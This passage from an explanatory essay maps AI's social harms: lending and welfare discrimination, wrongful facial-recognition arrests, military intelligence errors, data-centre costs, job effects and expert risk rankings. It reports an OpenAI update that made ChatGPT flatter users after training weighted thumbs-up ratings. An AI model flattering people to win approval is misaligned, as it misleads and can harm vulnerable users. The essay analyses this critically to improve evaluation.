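Slattery and colleagues also recorded whether each document described a risk as caused by AI systems or by people. For environmental harm, the cause given was AI systems in 46 per cent of cases and people in 29 per cent, although people decide to build data centres. For discrimination, the figures were 71 and 13 per cent. Gebru and her colleagues thought the pause letter also shifted responsibility from builders to machines. Slattery and colleagues were reporting other people's descriptions, and they say that dividing causes into "human" and "AI" is too simple.

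The repository's team acknowledges that it does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks affect one another. The number of documents that mention a risk is a poor measure of its severity. Only 21 per cent mention competitive races, yet a large panel of experts later put them among the five most severe risks. The team has since introduced a tool that links the repository to records of real incidents and to laws and policies (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026, *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*). Readers of the list still have to work out who gets hurt and who could prevent it.

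### Five things to record

Jecker and colleagues' table sorted dangers by whether they involved AI and whether they were existential. A map meant to guide decisions needs five fields for each entry:

- **The harm**, described closely enough that someone could count it.
- **Who bears it**, because the same error can harm one patient in one place and 40 in another.
- **The institution or incentive that produces it**, since this often points to a remedy that better software would not provide.
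- **The time scale**, meaning how soon the harm appears and how long it lasts.
- **Any route to catastrophe**, which can be empty. An empty field here doesn't make the harm less important to the people it hurts.

Most lists lack a field for institutions. Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, argues that anyone designing reforms should separate the technological side of AI from the social side. He wants companies to face strong antitrust enforcement, pay adequate taxes on their profits, and pay for the energy they use, and he notes that none of these measures is specific to AI. The separation is useful for choosing remedies but harder to maintain when explaining a harm, because a program's design and its owner's incentives often cause the damage together.

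### When people act on a machine's answer

A student loan case shows how hard that separation can be. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the lender Earnest Operations. She alleged that its automated scoring disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because it used the average default rate at an applicant's college. A lender has an obvious commercial reason to use that figure. But it also makes an applicant's score depend on other people's defaults, which reflect how many students arrived at the college with little money.

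Public bodies have different incentives but can run into similar problems. In June 2025 Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of Smart Check, a program Amsterdam had built to select welfare applications for closer inspection. The city tried hard to make it fair. An early version wrongly flagged too many people with a migrant background, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live trial the program then wrongly flagged too many Dutch citizens and women, and the city abandoned it. A council representing benefit claimants had advised against the project because its members objected to the program's underlying suspicion of applicants, which adjusting the data could not remove.

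The harm here is a refused loan or an intrusive inspection, and it can last for years. It is very unlikely to lead to catastrophe, because one lender's formula would not destroy the trust a country needs in an emergency.

The pattern is similar in policing, but the harm is faster and more frightening. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman, after facial recognition software listed him as a possible match for a man on blurry video. The *New York Times* reported that Williams was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and that his phone's location data placed him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

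The police department does not let officers arrest someone on a facial recognition match alone, so detectives showed the victim a set of photographs that included the matched man's, and she chose him. This safeguard is weaker than it appears because the software searches for the face that looks most like the culprit's. A witness who then picks that face adds little independent evidence. A more accurate program would make fewer mistakes, but the people it wrongly matched would look even more like the culprit. Most of the Americans known to have been wrongfully arrested this way are Black. Surveillance could also plausibly lead to catastrophe by making governments impossible to remove.

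In the armed forces, an error can have the gravest consequences within hours. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East in 2026 because of a faulty intelligence report prepared with AI. Branko Marcetic gives more of CNN's story in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to write about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot's output falsely included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air when officials checked the report and called off the operation.

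The Straits Times says an analyst misidentified the cargo, whereas Marcetic says a chatbot made it up. As with the Hugging Face break-in, both accounts can be right. Marcetic summarises CNN's explanation as mostly institutional: young analysts trusted the technology too much, and the Pentagon was pushing staff to adopt it quickly.

Marcetic uses the case to argue that people are too fixated on future superintelligence to notice what flawed AI already does. He also points out that a war between the United States and China could become nuclear and threaten humanity's survival. His best example of a present harm is therefore also a route to catastrophe that doesn't require superintelligence.

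Marcetic also cites a strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. According to the Bloomberg report he cites, American staff had cut the time spent checking targets from hours to a few minutes by feeding intelligence into Maven, Palantir's AI tool, and had assumed it would catch any errors. These events suggest that officers stopped checking for errors themselves although nobody had established that the software could do it. That is a more specific problem than Marcetic's claim that AI is "directly responsible" for deaths in war.

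### Costs that fall on other people

Chatbot users do not see what the electricity costs. In *Energy and AI* (April 2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected that this would more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of data centres' use. The global percentage is also a poor guide to who pays, because data centres are concentrated in certain places.

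PJM runs the power grid for about 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, DC. Its independent monitor calculated in 2025 that demand from data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of guaranteeing enough power for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 per person, though businesses pay some of it. Data centres also use water, and Bloomberg found in May 2025 that about two-thirds of the American data centres built or planned since 2022 were in areas already short of it. Chips require mining and become electronic waste, but AI's share of both is harder to measure.

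More efficient chips would reduce the electricity needed for each answer, but only a rule about who pays would protect a household in Ohio from bearing the costs. Schneier therefore wants companies to bear them. AI's electricity use could contribute to catastrophe through climate change, but that link is weak at present because data centres of every kind use such a small share of the world's electricity.

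Other harms and benefits differ between countries. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in richer countries had used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in poorer ones. Microsoft sells AI and counts its use as a benefit, which it isn't always, but people who never use AI can't gain much from it directly.

Some of the work that makes AI tools usable is done in the countries that use them less. In 2025 Equidem, a labour rights group, published interviews with people in countries including Colombia, Ghana and Kenya who label data or remove disturbing material for technology companies. They described about 60 cases of psychological harm, such as panic attacks and depression. Interviews collected by campaigners can't show how common this harm is, but they do show that contractors have an incentive to spend less on counselling, because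 they compete on price for technology companies' business.

These countries also have little say in the rules. The United Nations trade and development agency counted 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that had taken part in none of seven major international AI governance initiatives. Leaving these countries out could modestly raise the risk of catastrophe, because an outbreak or a cyberattack can start in a country that had no help preparing for it.

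Concentrated power differs from the other risks because it affects how well anyone can deal with them. Eight of the largest technology companies spent a record $71 million lobbying the American government in 2025, according to a study by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics (Raw Story, 2026). The figure covers all their lobbying, including on taxes and competition law, and doesn't show whether they got what they wanted.

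The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* adds that the industry's current path would take power away from the public "whether or not the technology even works well". Of the eight entries, this one has the clearest route to existential catastrophe, through permanent tyranny or gradual disempowerment. The loss of power is also slow, so no single year's lobbying total will look like an emergency.

### Chatbots as company

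In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These numbers measure how many people in distress talk to a chatbot, but not whether it caused their distress. About one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users. The evidence on cause is weaker. In a study published in March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, and lonely people may talk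 to it more.

The incentive is easier to document. Companies want users to enjoy their products and come back, and people enjoy being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that led ChatGPT to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training.

Marcetic also worries about students' dependence on AI. He writes that 95 per cent of them now have AI write essays or otherwise do their assignments. The headline he links to refers to using AI *with* assignments, which could range from checking a formula to handing in an essay written by AI. Dependence could lead to catastrophe by making people worse at overseeing AI, but this is speculative.

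### The entry on jobs, field by field

The map's entry on work should include lost jobs, which are the easiest harm to count, along with lower pay, duller or more closely monitored work, and entry-level jobs that employers never advertise. So far the measured effects are small. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, to official records of pay and hours. They found no change in either by the end of 2024 and ruled out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no visible disruption to the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

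A fuller map would show who bears the losses, because averages can hide harm concentrated in one group. Using records from the largest American payroll company, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

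This is compatible with the findings of no overall effect. Suppose, for illustration, that young people in exposed occupations make up 2 per cent of all workers. If their employment falls by 13 per cent, total employment falls by 0.26 per cent, which is too little to stand out in national statistics. AI may not explain the whole fall, because interest rates rose and technology companies stopped hiring at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firms to remove the effect of such shocks, but a firm short of money may cut its youngest programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

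Women could bear more of any later job losses. The International Labour Organization estimated in May 2025 that the jobs most exposed to automation make up 9.6 per cent of women's employment in rich countries and 3.5 per cent of men's, largely because so many women do clerical work.

A fuller map would include the institutions and incentives behind AI's social risks. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) discusses journalist Brian Merchant's view that, as part of an old struggle with workers, employers use AI as leverage to make work less skilled and jobs less secure. A threat to automate can hold down pay even if the software is mediocre, and a count of jobs lost to automation would miss that effect. Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers, but AI had already disrupted their lives, so the interviews can't show how widespread the problem is.

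Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time on average, but only 3 to 7 per cent of that gain went into higher pay. The results don't show why. Employers may have kept the rest, as Merchant would expect, or there may have been little to keep, because an hour saved each week is easily lost to other tasks.

A fuller map would show how soon each harm appears and how long it lasts. A freelance translator can lose clients within months, while a whole occupation may take decades to shrink. A small early loss can also last. Research on Canadians who graduated in recessions found that they earned less for about ten years than those who graduated in better economic times. If AI has closed off some first jobs since 2022, part of the damage will appear in the pay of the people affected when they are in their thirties.

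A fuller map would show how job losses could lead to catastrophe through gradual disempowerment, because people who lose their work also lose influence. Nothing measured so far suggests that AI has weakened workers' influence in this way, so the map should include a warning sign to watch, such as a steady fall in the share of national income that goes to wages.

Filled in like this, the entry gives a labour ministry a reason to collect payroll data by age and occupation, since the unemployment rate could stay low for years while young workers' job prospects worsened. It also shows that the evidence does not yet justify expensive emergency measures for the whole workforce.

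### All eight together

| Harm | Who bears it most | Institution or incentive | Time scale | Route to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in loans, benefits and hiring | Minorities, migrants, poorer applicants | Cheap proxies for risk; suspicion of claimants | Immediate; effects last years | Weak: loss of trust |
| Lost work and lower pay | Young workers in exposed jobs; clerical staff | Employers' bargaining power | Months to decades | Possible: loss of influence |
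| Wrongful arrest and constant surveillance | People the police already watch closely | Pressure to name a suspect; weak checks | Hours to years | Strong if it makes a government irremovable |
| Errors in military intelligence and targeting | Civilians near the target; potentially everyone | Haste; trust in the tool | Minutes to days | Direct: war between nuclear powers |
| Concentrated economic and political power | Citizens, workers, smaller firms | High cost of computing; lobbying | Years to decades | Strong: tyranny or disempowerment |
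| Energy, water and hardware costs | Households and towns near data centres | Rules that spread costs over all customers | Years | Weak: climate change |
| Dependence on chatbots | Lonely, ill or very young users | Rewards for keeping users happy | Weeks to years | Speculative: worse human oversight |
| Unequal gains and losses between countries | Data workers; countries with little say | Contractors competing on price; closed negotiations | Years to decades | Modest: weak defences abroad |

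The harms also affect one another. A company with enough political influence can resist rules on electricity prices, and workers who fear losing their jobs are less likely to report a program's mistakes. A longer version should include rows for disinformation, fraud and attacks on AI systems.

### What an evaluator would do differently

OpenAI's flattering update shows what can happen when tests omit a harm. The company ran its usual evaluations before release, and users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later admitted that it had no specific test for flattery. An entry on dependence in the map would have given evaluators a reason to write such a test, because the entry lists the incentive to please users as the cause.

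The same entry would make the tests longer. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and could weaken over long ones. A person who depends on a chatbot talks to it for hours, so a test based on the answer to one alarming question would miss the most dangerous conversations.

For policing, lending and military intelligence, the evaluator would need to test people and software together. Suppose an intelligence agency plans to use one of two models to draft 5,000 reports a year. These figures are invented:

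| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing an invented fact | 4%, or 200 | 2%, or 100 |
| Share of those that analysts catch | 90% | 50% |
| False reports that get through | 20 | 50 |

Model B makes half as many errors, so it would score better on a test of the model alone. But the agency would be safer with Model A, which marks its guesses, because Model B writes so confidently that analysts miss half of its mistakes. If the agency halved the time for checking, both figures in the last row could rise even if the models stayed the same. The evaluator should therefore state how much checking the result assumes.

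Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use their 24 subdomains of AI risk as a checklist before releasing a system. That would have prompted someone at OpenAI to think about overreliance, but a company could also mark all 24 items as considered without examining them closely. A checklist is more useful if each item requires a result that could delay the release.

Evaluators cannot assess several entries by experimenting on a model, such as next year's water shortage in Arizona or the effect of lobbying on Congress. Those entries are matters for a utility regulator, a competition authority or a legislature, and leaving them out keeps the evaluator's list short enough to finish.

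### The complaint that a broad map sets no priorities

A regulator with a limited budget may find a map with eight entries, let alone 1,725 risks, more harmful than helpful. Every entry matters to somebody, and if the map doesn't rank them, officials may be tempted to do whatever is easiest. Discussing the other risks could also delay work on the gravest one.

One response is to ask experts to rank the risks. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess the repository's 24 subdomains for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause various degrees of harm by late 2030. The highest degree, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths,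 more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

If governments and companies carried on as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe. With practical, affordable precautions, five stayed above 10 per cent:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with precautions |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
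| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 11% |

Three of the five are social or environmental, and AI pursuing its own goals is just below them at 9 per cent. Context sceptics could cite this as support from a wide group of specialists, but the support is limited because $100 billion is a low threshold for a catastrophe. Two million people losing $50,000 each in wages would reach it, and the total is about a third of 1 per cent of one year's output in the United States. The scale therefore puts a mild recession in the same category as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. Each expert also rated only risks in their own field, which may have raised the ratings, since people seldom specialise in dangers they think trivial.

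The panel did not produce a clear ranking either. On a five-point scale of severity without new precautions, the top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49. When the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Overreliance on AI came eighth in that vote but 20th for severity. The five-year limit also biases the results against slow harms such as the loss of entry-level jobs.

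Few people have to rank all of AI's risks. Saeri and colleagues also asked their panel who should deal with each risk. For nearly all of them, the panel gave most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI, and judged the public and the users of AI to be the most vulnerable. Slattery told MIT Sloan that a key aim of the study was to work out "who needs to do what differently". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that guardrails on models may not be enough for some risks, which may also need competition policy and protection for workers. Different officials already do those jobs. A labour inspector and a laboratory that tests models for biological dangers usually have separate budgets and need different skills, so neither has to wait for the other.

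Each body can then rank the few entries it controls by how many people the harm affects, how badly it affects them, whether anyone can undo it, and how much the body could do about it. An AI evaluator would probably rank errors in military intelligence above flattery, because those errors could lead to a war, which can't be reversed the way a software update can. A utility regulator might control only one entry.

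The objection still applies to people who divide a limited supply of money or time, such as finance ministers and those who set a legislature's timetable. They can use the map to see what each choice would neglect and who would suffer as a result, but not where the next $10 million would do the most good. A minister could at least start with the entries for which no other body is responsible, because others are least likely to correct a mistake there.
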